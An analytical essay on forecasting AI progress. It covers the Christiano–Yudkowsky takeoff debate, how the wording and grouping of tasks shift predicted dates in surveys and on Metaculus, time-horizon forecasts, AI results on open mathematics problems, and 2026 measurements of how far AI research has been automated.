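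The reply was that every new product shows a jump like this, because its category is defined so that it starts out empty. The first scooter of a new brand is an example. The jump disappears in a broader category such as translation, since tourists were already using Babelfish, a free online translator, in the 1990s, and the translation industry takes in around $60 billion a year. Christiano's prediction was about what happens after a product's first sale.

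Christiano expected revenue from Codex, OpenAI's 2021 coding model, to reach some starting level below $10 million a year quite quickly and then double every year. Yudkowsky would not have been very surprised by either five years of stagnation or a massive leap within two years. They tried to design a bet on whether the revenue curve would be smooth or jumpy, but had trouble because the size of each step would depend on when OpenAI chose to release new versions, and competition could keep revenue well below the product's value to its users.

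Christiano later tried to count revenue as evidence, guessing that large, general deep-learning systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023. On the gradual view, AI revenue passes through every level up to tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. On the fast view, takeoff could begin at any level. Suppose that someone who holds the fast view thinks each tenfold range between $10 million and $10 trillion is equally likely. The probability that takeoff has not yet begun when revenue reaches $R$ dollars is then

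$$P = 1 - \frac{\log_{10}(R/10^7)}{6}$$

At $1 billion this is two thirds, so reaching that level without a takeoff multiplies the odds on the gradual view by 1.5. At $100 billion it is one third, so the odds are three times their starting value.

A critic objected that language models might be a completely different kind of system from the ones that eventually take off, in which case a belief in fast takeoff would imply nothing about chatbot revenue. Christiano answered that if any kind of AI transforms the economy first, then takeoff is slow, whatever people call it.

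Christiano seems right that the fast view requires earlier AI to have a limited effect, so very large revenues would count against it. But the critic had a point about smaller revenues. Anyone who knew the size of the translation industry could have expected AI to earn $1 billion eventually, so reaching that level should have changed few minds.

### Where a crowded field ends

Christiano explains AlphaGo and similar surprises by saying that few people had been working on the problem. When a large laboratory takes over from an individual's hobby project, big gains are easy to find. Once many well-funded teams are competing, they have already found the easy gains, and progress becomes smooth. Christiano expected companies to invest hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars in AI before takeoff, which would make another surprise like AlphaGo unlikely. If total spending went from $100 billion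 to $1 trillion in a single year, he would move closer to Yudkowsky's view.

A simple model shows why crowding should help. Suppose discoveries arrive at random and independently, and progress averages 10 points a year.

| Discoveries per year | Size of each | Average yearly progress | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| 10 | 1 point | 10 points | 3.2 points |
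| 100 | 0.1 points | 10 points | 1 point |

But whether a field counts as crowded depends on where someone draws its boundaries. Building heavier-than-air flying machines was not a crowded field when the Wright brothers started, while flight in general, which included balloons and airships, was somewhat more crowded. Similarly, when a start-up beats large companies, someone who accepts the crowding argument can say that the start-up's particular problem was uncrowded, even though the software industry was crowded.

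Yudkowsky, in the exchange with Christiano, raised the possibility that the decisive system might come from an unusual area of AI where somebody invests a billion dollars before anyone else has invested a hundred million. Christiano's view rules this out only if the decisive technology is a clear example of what the industry already spends its money on.

A commenter extended the point with a hypothetical in which a small group invents "Technology X" and it leads to a sudden takeoff. A defender of the crowding argument could still save the theory afterwards by saying that AI was crowded but Technology X was not. One possible answer is that transformative AI will have to be good at science, and many people are already trying to use AI for science. But this answer needs a reason to choose "science AI" as the category rather than something else. Unless someone chooses the category before the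 result is known, the theory can fit almost any outcome.

Supporters of the crowding argument had two reasonable replies. The first was that progress should be jumpy in narrow fields and smooth in broad ones, so drawing a broad category isn't arbitrary if the forecast is about something broad, such as AI's effect on the whole economy. The critic accepted this but noted that a few inventions matter far more than the rest. Averaging over military technology makes the Manhattan Project look like a small step, even though the atomic bombs it built changed the world. Progress in the table above is smooth only if all the discoveries are of similar size.

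Christiano's own reply was that new technologies usually start out worse than the ones they replace, as early cars did, and then improve faster. In important areas, he argued, people notice and start investing well before the new technology catches up, so an observer can track both technologies and estimate when the new one will overtake the old. If Technology X follows this pattern, many groups will already be working on it by the time it matters. Critics answered that a technology gets little money while it is still bad, which leaves much room for rapid gains once people switch to it.

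The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. A field may attract many people because it offers a steady supply of small, profitable improvements. If so, the number of people working in AI shows what kind of progress is available now, but is much weaker evidence that no large discovery remains. Someone could investigate this by choosing a set of technologies without knowing their histories, recording how much people were spending on each, and counting the jumps in progress. The dispute is partly factual, but such data won't help settle it until both sides agree on where one field ends and another begins.

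### Continuous in what?

Some of the disagreement came from comparing ideas with results. One commenter gave the example of sorting a list of $n$ items, which takes roughly $n^2$ steps with simple methods such as insertion sort and roughly $n \log_2 n$ with merge sort. For a million items, merge sort reduces the number of steps from a trillion to about 20 million, a 50,000-fold improvement from one idea. For ten items, the improvement is only about threefold.

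John von Neumann wrote down merge sort in 1945, when hardly any computers existed, and a machine from 1938 could already merge stacks of cards in order. The idea was a big step, but it didn't suddenly speed up computer sorting, because nobody had been sorting long lists by computer with a slower method. Christiano thought that large jumps in performance were rare even in algorithms, and guessed that they accounted for about 10 percent of progress on problems people care about. The commenter ended up agreeing that performance on a task is much more continuous than ideas are, because turning an idea into results takes money, work and further ideas.

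If researchers find an idea that leads to transformative AI, they may need years of engineering to make it work or get a fairly good version almost at once. Software often needs less engineering than a new engine or a power station, so the second possibility deserves more weight in AI than the history of machines suggests.

Another critic argued that "continuous takeoff" is a bad name for Christiano's view, because a continuous trend can still be hard to predict. An S-shaped curve, for example, is very hard to extend before it has begun to level off, while a staircase with even steps is discontinuous but easy to predict after the first few. The critic thought the two sides disagree about how closely future progress will resemble past progress, and suggested calling their views "historical" and "ahistorical", or "regular" and "irregular".

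These names are an improvement because, in the model of random discoveries, progress comes in steps whether there is one discovery a year or a hundred, but it is easy to forecast only when there are a hundred. Using the new names still requires choosing a category, since progress can be regular in text prediction and irregular in the ability to write working programs.

### A prediction that could have separated them

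Christiano repeatedly asked Yudkowsky for a prediction that they could check before the end of the world. This was difficult because, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, both expected steady growth, but Yudkowsky expected it to continue only until everyone suddenly died. They eventually found a question on which their forecasts differed, about AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but it was only loosely related to takeoff.

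A more relevant possible test was whether world output would grow by 10 percent in a year. Christiano thought this was very likely to happen before any catastrophe, while Yudkowsky thought political opposition would make it hard to achieve. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic, which seems fair. But 10 percent growth might come only shortly before takeoff, too late for the answer to be much use.

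The most useful disagreement was about AI research. Christiano expected AI to automate it gradually and to speed up the whole field well before any takeoff. AI doing all of the research sounded to Yudkowsky like something that would happen only after the end of the world. Several years in which AI did a growing share of the work, and progress sped up without running away, would have favoured Christiano, and a leap from modest help to runaway improvement within weeks would have favoured Yudkowsky.

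Even this prediction depended on a choice of category. Yudkowsky asked whether an old-fashioned algorithm would count if it saved researchers a month by helping to design a chip, or whether journal editors also had to work twice as fast. Christiano meant the output of the entire field, including its actual bottlenecks. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could measure this and asked what the vertical axis of the graph would be. Christiano's suggestions included how fast the computing power needed for a given task falls.

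With that metric, Christiano and Yudkowsky could have written a fairly precise forecast in 2021. They would have had to choose a list of tasks, measure how fast the required computing power was falling, and agree on how to separate AI's contribution from that of extra staff and money. Christiano could then have predicted that AI would double the rate of decline, and that at least several months would pass before it doubled again. Yudkowsky would have had to say how likely a much shorter gap was. A long gap would have been evidence against Yudkowsky's view but wouldn't have refuted it, because a critical point could still lie at a level of ability that no system had reached.

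## Forecasts that depended on how the task was defined

A forecast about several tasks needs a rule for combining their results into one answer. As a hypothetical example, suppose AI becomes able to do five tasks in the following years.

| Task | Year |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a meeting | 2022 |
| Drafting a contract | 2024 |
| Fixing a software bug | 2025 |
| Running a laboratory experiment | 2031 |
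| Fitting a kitchen | 2040 |

"AI can do at least one of these tasks" comes true in 2022. The average success rate passes 50 percent in 2025, if each task's rate is 0 percent before its date and 100 percent from then on. "AI can do all of these tasks" comes true only in 2040. Forecasters who agreed about every task could therefore publish dates 18 years apart. "AI can do any of these tasks" is the worst wording, because "any" can mean "at least one", which gives 2022, or "all", which gives 2040.

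If $T_i$ is the date for task $i$ and the number of tasks is odd, the three dates are

$$T_{\text{any}} = \min_i T_i \qquad T_{\text{average}} = \operatorname{median}_i T_i \qquad T_{\text{all}} = \max_i T_i$$

Adding a task to the list can never bring the "all" date forward, and one very hard task can delay it by decades.

Uncertainty about each task widens the gap between "any" and "all" forecasts. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI has an even chance of being able to do each of the five tasks by 2030, and treats the tasks as independent. The chance that AI can do at least one by then is $1 - 0.5^5$, or 97 percent. The chance is 50 percent for most of them and 3 percent for all five. If all five tasks depended on the same breakthrough, each of these chances would be 50 percent. So the probability that AI can do all the tasks by a given date also depends on whether the abilities arrive together.

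### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about human-level AI in two ways. In its 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered, it asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). It also asked when machines could do the same for every occupation, which it called full automation of labour. For both questions, it told respondents to consider what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

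Survey respondents predicted that machines would be able to do every occupation about 70 years after they could beat people at every task. If an occupation is just a collection of tasks, the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, because machines that beat people at every task could also do every job. Respondents in the two earlier surveys also gave a later date for occupations. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which covers the first of those surveys, reports a forecast of 122 years until full automation.

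| Survey | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap but suggest some possible explanations. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents were asked to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then to name a job likely to be among the last that machines could take over. Some may have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations, or may have estimated when machines would be adopted rather than when they could do the work, despite the instructions.

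The request to name a late occupation seems a plausible explanation for the later dates, because it makes people think of the hardest case just before they answer a question about all cases. Someone who reads "every task" without examples may picture a typical task and give a date closer to the one for an average task. A future survey could test this by asking half the respondents to name the hardest task first.

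The forecasts also depended on the format of the answer. Half of the respondents gave the year by which they thought the chance would reach 10, 50 or 90 percent. The others gave the chance for fixed dates, such as 10, 20 or 50 years ahead. The first group put an even chance of machines that beat people at every task 17 years away, while the second put it 34 years away. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 were launched.

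The survey also asked about 39 tasks, most of which respondents expected to be feasible within ten years. They put the last one, solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, 27 years away, in 2050, three years after the survey's forecast for when machines would beat people at every task. The two answers don't strictly contradict each other, since human workers hadn't solved those problems either. But probably few respondents had this in mind, and different people answered the two questions.

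### A bundle of four tests

Forecasters often try to make a vague idea precise by requiring an AI to pass several tests. On the forecasting site Metaculus, Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, uses four:

1. pass a fairly easy version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation;
2. do well on Winograd schemas, sentences in which only common sense reveals what a pronoun refers to;
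3. match a good student on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam;
4. learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen image alone and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

This question resolves only when all four tests are met, so the last one determines the date. *Metacalculus Bet Update* (Blockchain.News, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the business professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the four as met. By his count, GPT-3 had passed the Winograd test, GPT-4 the SAT and GPT-4.5 the Turing test, which left only the Atari game. This count is generous, because the question requires a single system to pass all four. It also limits how many SAT exams the system's training data may include, and data drawn from much of the internet probably includes many.

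Around mid-2026 the question was still open, and the median forecast on Metaculus was September 2027. Forecasters may have been estimating when somebody would train a general-purpose model to play a game from 1984, test it under the stated conditions and announce the result, which AI companies have little reason to hurry to do. A reader who sees only the question's title might instead conclude that forecasters thought AI wasn't yet even weakly general.

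A harder Metaculus question about general AI had a median of November 2030. According to Longterm Wiki, its criteria include general robotic abilities and a two-hour Turing test with images and audio, in which the judges try to expose the machine. If robots lag behind, the question could stay open for years after AI has overtaken people at all office work.

The choice of tests can also affect forecasts about takeoff. Another question on the site is how many months will pass between weakly general AI and superintelligence, and the median forecast was 28. If the starting date comes from the four tests, a year's delay in passing the Atari test would make the measured takeoff a year shorter, even if nothing else about AI changed.

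### Two forecasts of time horizons

Forecasts of a model's time horizon avoid this problem by tracking a single number, the length of task that the model completes half of the time. These forecasts have still been hard to judge.

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought at the start of 2025 that very fast progress was plausible that year, especially on programming tasks that are easy to check. This might have meant an eight-hour horizon on METR's measure by August, near-perfect scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and 75 to 80 percent on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) reports that GPT-5, then the newest model, had a horizon of a little over two hours. The horizon had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and a long-run figure of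 about 210. Greenblatt thought the faster rate might come from a single bump when OpenAI released o3.

Greenblatt concluded that progress would stay fairly steady, with the time horizon doubling about every 170 days and reaching two working weeks around the start of 2028. He lowered his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research from 25 to 15 percent by the start of 2029, and from 50 to 45 percent by the start of 2033.

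In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra made a similar forecast on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The longest published horizon was then 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon METR would report by the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Reaching the median would require the horizon to double every 174 days. METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, and growth at that rate would lead to about 40 hours, so Cotra was treating the recent trend as an optimistic case.

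Weeks later, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. On a log scale, that was already more than half the growth Cotra had expected for the whole year. In a follow-up on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra raised the guess for the end of 2026 to over 100 hours. Greenblatt had expected roughly 80 hours at the end of 2027.

The estimate for Opus 4.6 is too imprecise to show that the jump Greenblatt missed in 2025 arrived in February 2026. Its 95 percent interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. GPT-5's horizon on METR's revised tasks was about three and a half hours. If that had doubled every 170 days, it would have reached seven and a half hours by the time Opus 4.6 came out, which is well inside the interval. The bottom of the interval is about where Opus 4.5 already was in November, so there may have been almost no progress since then. The top is nearly three times Cotra's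 forecast for December, so that forecast may already have been too low by February.

Cotra's January forecast was about the longest horizon that METR reports, but METR had few tasks long enough to measure a horizon of 24 hours. Cotra noted that METR would need to make new ones, which would change the mix of tasks. If METR can't measure longer horizons, the horizon it reports could fall short of the forecast even if models have far exceeded it.

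The revised guess of over 100 hours applies to tasks like METR's, whose instructions leave some room for interpretation. Cotra thought models had probably already passed 100 hours on extremely well-specified tasks, such as writing a compiler for the C programming language.

The length of a task also becomes ambiguous at this scale. A hundred sums that take someone 50 minutes are really a hundred half-minute tasks, and Cotra suspects that many month-long software projects are similar collections of shorter jobs. One of Cotra's colleagues proposed measuring how long a large team would take instead. Suppose a project takes one person 600 hours, but a team can split it into pieces and finish in 60. If AI agents can split it equally well, a model that can handle 60-hour pieces has a horizon of 600 hours measured by one person's time and 60 hours measured by the team's. As tasks grow longer and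 easier to divide, the one-person measure could rise sharply while the team measure rises steadily.

Cotra's January post also forecast a score of 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index by the end of the year. Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 174 in November, so the forecast was too low by roughly four months of progress, although Epoch AI has since changed the index. Measured by the index, progress that year was slightly faster than Cotra expected, while the revision from 24 to 100 hours suggests it was far faster.

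### A gold medal and the hardest problem

Forecasts of AI progress in mathematics have depended on wording just as much as those in software, even though mathematics has clearer right answers. After their 2021 debate about takeoff, Christiano put the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at under 8 percent, while Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent.

In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) recounts. Few mathematicians had expected AI to get that good so quickly. Each problem is worth seven points, so five perfect solutions score 35, the cut-off for gold that year. Google DeepMind's systems had solved one fewer problem in 2024 and scored 28, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

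Yudkowsky had given this result twice the probability that Christiano had, so it should double the odds that an undecided reader gives to Yudkowsky's view of progress in mathematics. That is a fairly small update for such a famous result, because both had thought it unlikely.

Christiano had also given a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in the contest, which is usually the sixth. In 2025 the gold-winning models all failed the sixth problem, so this question and the one about winning gold had different answers, even though they sound like versions of the same forecast.

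Success at the Olympiad is limited evidence that AI can do research, since somebody already knows the answer to every Olympiad problem. In January 2026, Cotra put the chance that AI would be able to solve the hardest problem of that year's Olympiad by December at about 80 percent. She was about equally confident that AI would still be unable to write, from scratch, a paper that a top mathematics or theoretical computer science journal or conference could publish. Researchers in the 2023 survey had been far more cautious, estimating that AI was 22 years away from proving theorems worthy of top journals.

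On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts at least three results of the highest theoretical interest. Six weeks later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, while working with the company's internal models (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). The milestone that the survey had put 27 years away was therefore reached in about three years, if its definition allows the AI to work with a mathematician.

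### Thirty-two problems in six months

To measure how much had changed, djbinder looked at the 100 open problems that papers mention most often. Thirty-two had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four.

These figures are enough for a rough calculation with AI Impacts' measure of discontinuity. At most 31 resolutions in 34 years is a rate of at most 0.91 a year, so

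$$D \ge \frac{32}{0.91} - 0.5 \approx 35 \text{ years}$$

A longer record gives a larger figure. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* looked at conjectures on Wikipedia and found that about half of them remained open after 100 years, though it warns of several biases. If all of djbinder's 100 problems had been open at the start, resolving 32 of them at that rate would take

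$$100 \times \log_2\frac{100}{68} \approx 56 \text{ years}$$

Either way the jump is far bigger than the leads of a few months that people argue about on capability indexes.

The six-month window makes little difference to the size of the jump. Counting over a full year, with no further resolutions, would subtract one year instead of half a year. The window matters much more for claims about pace. Thirty-two resolutions in six months is a rate of 64 a year, 70 times the earlier rate, but 32 in a calendar year is only 35 times the earlier rate. Nobody knows yet which rate will better predict 2027. OpenAI also published hundreds of results on a single day, so some of the apparent suddenness comes from when companies chose to release their results.

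With a fixed list, the number of problems solved in each period will eventually fall because fewer remain. Suppose all 100 problems are open and AI solves 32 percent of the remaining ones every six months. It will solve 32, then 22, then 15, even though its success rate never changes.

### What the list leaves out

The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) points out that anyone can generate open problems, for instance by asking for a very distant digit of pi. Very few are worth attention, because solving most of them would teach mathematicians nothing. An analyst could therefore get almost any percentage of problems solved by AI by choosing which problems to list.

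Ranking problems by mentions is a reasonable way to keep out pointless ones, but it can favour problems that stayed open for a long time. Suppose that a set of problems was posed in 1990 and that papers mention each one ten times a year until someone solves it. A problem still open in 2026 would have 360 mentions, while one solved in 2000 would have only 100. A list of problems with at least 200 mentions would contain no solutions from before 2010, so the recent burst would look larger than it was. But a famous solution also attracts many mentions of its own, and a good ranking would have to adjust for both effects.

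Other lists from 2026 have much lower success rates.

| List | How its makers chose the problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| djbinder's 100 | Mentions in papers | 32% in six months |
| ProofAtlas's 500 | Importance, as judged by language models | 18% in OpenAI's October release |
| About 4,000 that OpenAI tried | OpenAI's selection | 6% fully, 9% including partial results |
| Epoch AI's 50 | A computer program can check the answer | 6% by August |

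The dates differ, so the table can't show which list was hardest. The ProofAtlas figure comes from Leech and colleagues, who found that 90 of its 500 problems were among OpenAI's results. They also mention that OpenAI had earlier announced a 45 percent success rate, presumably on a different selection of problems.

The last row is FrontierMath: Open Problems, which Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* describes as unsolved problems whose solutions a program could verify, such as finding a particular large matrix. According to an August 2026 discussion at Understanding AI, AI had solved three of the 50, mostly less interesting ones. The discussion recommended the list because it gives a clear total against which to count successes, which announcements of individual successes usually lack.

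The number of solutions can also jump because a company tries more problems with the same model. The OpenAI results each took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, so the company could try thousands of problems that no mathematician had time for. At a 6 percent success rate, 100 attempts produce six full solutions and 4,000 produce about 240.

The number of problems solved in a given period also depends on how solutions are recorded. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős, and Quanta Magazine reports that 111 of them moved from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025. That is about 67 a year, slightly more than djbinder's annualised 64, and it predates the 2026 results. But the list includes many obscure problems, and mathematicians had solved some of the 111 problems years earlier without anyone updating the site. A problem's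 resolution date should be the date of its proof, which may be long before anyone notices it.

AI's jump seems to extend well beyond the narrow category of finding counterexamples to conjectures. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among OpenAI's 372 results, or 21 percent. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, djbinder finds that counterexamples make up about a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade.

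### Solved or not solved

A count of solved problems leaves out partial progress, which is common in mathematics. In ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), 243 of the 500 entries are open problems with solved special cases, and none of them would add to the count.

The Riemann hypothesis shows how much the definition of a task can matter. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of a function that governs the spacing of prime numbers all lie on the centre line of a vertical strip. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros only from a narrowing sliver at the edge. OpenAI's October release included a proof that none lie in the outer eighth of the strip on either side. On any list that contained only the full hypothesis, the number of solved problems did not change in October and rose by one in November, when Alpöge proved the rest.

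Measured by the share of the strip without zeros, progress went from roughly 0 to 25 percent in October and to 100 percent in November. Giving partial credit this way splits the jump into two steps, but both are still very large after more than a century of almost no movement. Counting the problem only as solved or unsolved explains some of the suddenness, but clearly not most of it.

The category of "open" problems excludes those that mathematicians could easily solve, so an AI that is slightly worse than they are may solve none of them. Suppose that problems are spread evenly along a scale of difficulty starting at 100, with two at each point, and that people have solved everything up to 150. Suppose also that an AI improves by a steady 14 points a year.

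| Year | AI's ability | All problems it can solve | Open problems it can solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 122 | 44 | 0 |
| 2 | 136 | 72 | 0 |
| 3 | 150 | 100 | 0 |
| 4 | 164 | 128 | 28 |
| 5 | 178 | 156 | 56 |

In this hypothetical case, the number of problems the AI can solve rises by 28 every year, but someone who counts only open problems sees none solved for three years and then rapid progress. Real problems aren't ordered so neatly by difficulty, and some stay open only because few people have tried them. Still, counting only open problems probably explains part of the 2026 burst.

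Scores on problems with known answers are consistent with that explanation. AI had already solved five of the six Olympiad problems in 2025, so it could gain only one more. On the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult problems with known answers, the best score rose from about 2 to 24 percent when OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. In January 2026, Cotra expected it to reach about 80 percent by the end of the year. Scores on both tests rose fastest before the wave of solutions to open problems began, and by 2026 there was less and less room for another large gain. On Epoch AI's mathematics index, which has no such ceiling, GPT-6 Astra's record was only four points above its overall score, or about three and a half months of progress at the general rate.

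So mathematics advanced by at least 35 years on one measure and by months on the other. The count of open problems is much closer to what mathematicians care about, but the index is a better guide to whether the underlying ability suddenly changed, provided its hardest questions are hard enough.

### Writing a question that someone can settle

"Will AI do original mathematical research by the end of 2028?" is nearly useless as a forecast, since supporters of either answer could already defend it with examples from 2026. A more useful version would be:

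*Of the problems on djbinder's list that were open on 1 December 2026, how many will have a complete solution, dated no later than 31 December 2028, that a proof checker has accepted and whose main argument came from an AI system given only the problem and published literature?*

Asking how many problems will be solved avoids choosing between "any" and "all", and forecasters can still give the chance that at least one, at least half or all of them will be solved. The fixed list prevents people from adding easy problems later. Slow publication can't change the answer because the question uses the date of the proof, though it should also say how long to wait for late announcements.

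The definition of "complete solution" should still explicitly include disproofs, and the question should specify how to treat a proof that depends on another unproved conjecture. It should also name someone to judge what counts as the "main argument", because a mathematician may suggest one crucial step while the AI does everything else. Cotra notes that such a forecast strictly needs a limit on computing costs too, and suggests roughly what a person would charge for the same job.

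A precise threshold doesn't help settle a forecast if nobody can observe whether it has been met. Cotra defines near-full automation of AI research as the point where the leading company could fire all its technical staff and progress would slow by less than 25 percent. This is much clearer than "AI does the research", but no company is going to run that test. The forecast would need a measurable substitute, such as the results of a trial in which some projects run without human researchers.

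A question about a benchmark should also have a rule for what happens if the test becomes too easy or its owner stops running it. For example, a forecast of METR's time horizon could count any estimate above the measurable range as "over 16 hours", without an exact figure.

Before publishing a forecasting question, the author can describe a few borderline outcomes to two people who disagree about AI and ask each to decide independently how the question should resolve. These might include a proof by a mathematician who used AI throughout, or a solution to every case except one. If their answers differ, the author should decide which outcomes count and clarify the wording.

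## AI research automation in 2026 under different groupings of tasks

When Christiano and Yudkowsky debated takeoff in 2021, they could not agree on how to measure AI's contribution to AI research. By late 2026, AI companies and outside evaluators had published several measurements. Some readers concluded that AI was already doubling the pace of progress, and others that it was far less capable than the best-known forecasts assume. The measurements cover different tasks, and several have no earlier result to compare with, so only some can show whether AI's ability to do research jumped in 2026.

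"AI research" is a very broad category. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report subtitled "The view inside OpenAI", uses a classification by Epoch AI that divides the work into six phases:

1. deciding what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources;
2. designing research ideas and engineering specifications;
3. building code and datasets;
4. running training, tests and hardware;
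5. analysing experiments and models;
6. communicating findings and decisions.

OpenAI sorted its coding agents' output by type of work. In January, the output was mostly code for research and infrastructure. By August, agents were doing more of every type of work, especially technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the total. A success rate for "research tasks given to agents" therefore gives very little information about how well agents do high-level planning.

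Many tasks in the building and running phases are verifiable, meaning a computer can check the result quickly and automatically. Developers can therefore train models on them by rewarding successful attempts. It is much harder to train models this way to choose a research direction, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

### Verifiable tasks and judgment tasks

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's time horizons. The new task set adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working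 week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

The update implies a doubling time of about 110 days. METR's January estimates were 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024, so growth is very fast but shows no obvious change of pace. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025. Doubling every 110 days, this would reach about 43 hours in eleven months, which is close to the reported "about a working week", so the level doesn't look like a jump either. However, "about a working week" is too rough to distinguish this rate from a slightly slower one, and the tasks have changed again.

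METR also gave models tasks that need judgment. The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They also designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers rated.

Reports on the second task disagree. Newsroom America reports that METR staff did not consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful, but also that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both could be true if an evaluation can reach the bar without being useful to METR. Faisal writes that no model cleared the bar on judgment-heavy work, which is consistent with the "borderline" rating only if a borderline result doesn't count as clearing the bar. The quoted ratings probably deserve more weight than the paraphrases because they appear to be METR's own words.

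If they are right, counting useful evaluations gives a score of zero, while the graded ratings show clear improvement within a year. Partial credit is rising while the pass rate stays near zero, so the number of useful evaluations could soon appear to jump. But two ratings a year apart can't show whether the improvement was sudden, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

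METR's tests of individual Anthropic models show a similar split. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, but METR judged the advance "roughly on-trend". On a more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise.

METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.1 on three tests that differ in how easy they are to score: Sunlight, an open-ended research task that ends in a written report; a benchmark of conceptual argument; and Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly. METR also had Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks.

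METR (2026) then called Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks", but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. It based this judgment mainly on the speedrun and on information from Anthropic. The speedrun is a single optimisation task, which is a narrow basis for a claim about verifiable tasks in general, especially since five optimisation tasks accounted for much of Opus 4.6's apparent leap in February.

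### What OpenAI's researchers delegated

A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), came out on 18 November with the subtitle "The jagged frontier". It looks at tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to coding agents during their ordinary work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the estimated share that agents completed without human intervention:

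| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates also vary widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes this second type of work as core software engineering. Someone could therefore report that agents do most research tasks or fail most of them, depending on which tasks they meant.

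In the seven months since March, the odds of success nearly tripled for the shorter tasks and rose about 3.6-fold for the longer ones.

But the delegated tasks changed between March and October. In September, OpenAI said that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level work. If the tasks within each band became harder, the table understates progress. A shift towards monitoring would make it overstate progress, because agents are good at monitoring. Suppose researchers delegate only two kinds of task, monitoring and serving code, and agents' success rates stay at 79 percent for monitoring and 25 percent for serving code. If monitoring grows from 10 to 40 percent of the tasks, the overall success rate rises from 30 to 47 percent even though the agents haven't improved. OpenAI could separate the agents' improvement from changes in the tasks by testing new agents on a saved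 sample of tasks from March.

The scoring method may also have skewed the sample towards verifiable tasks. For the September report, an AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which are probably more common in judgment work.

Requiring success without human help also lowers the figures. Over the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October and OpenAI counted success in the same way, the agents that completed 35 percent of tasks alone would have completed over 70 percent when tasks with human help are included. An agent that needs one correction during a day's work can't do unattended research, but it may save a researcher several hours.

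OpenAI's figures on usage also grew quickly. Before June, agents' total running time was less than the research staff's total working time, but by mid-August agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday by the staff. Agents had overtaken the staff in the amount of work attempted, but not necessarily in the amount accomplished, because an agent can run for hours and produce nothing useful.

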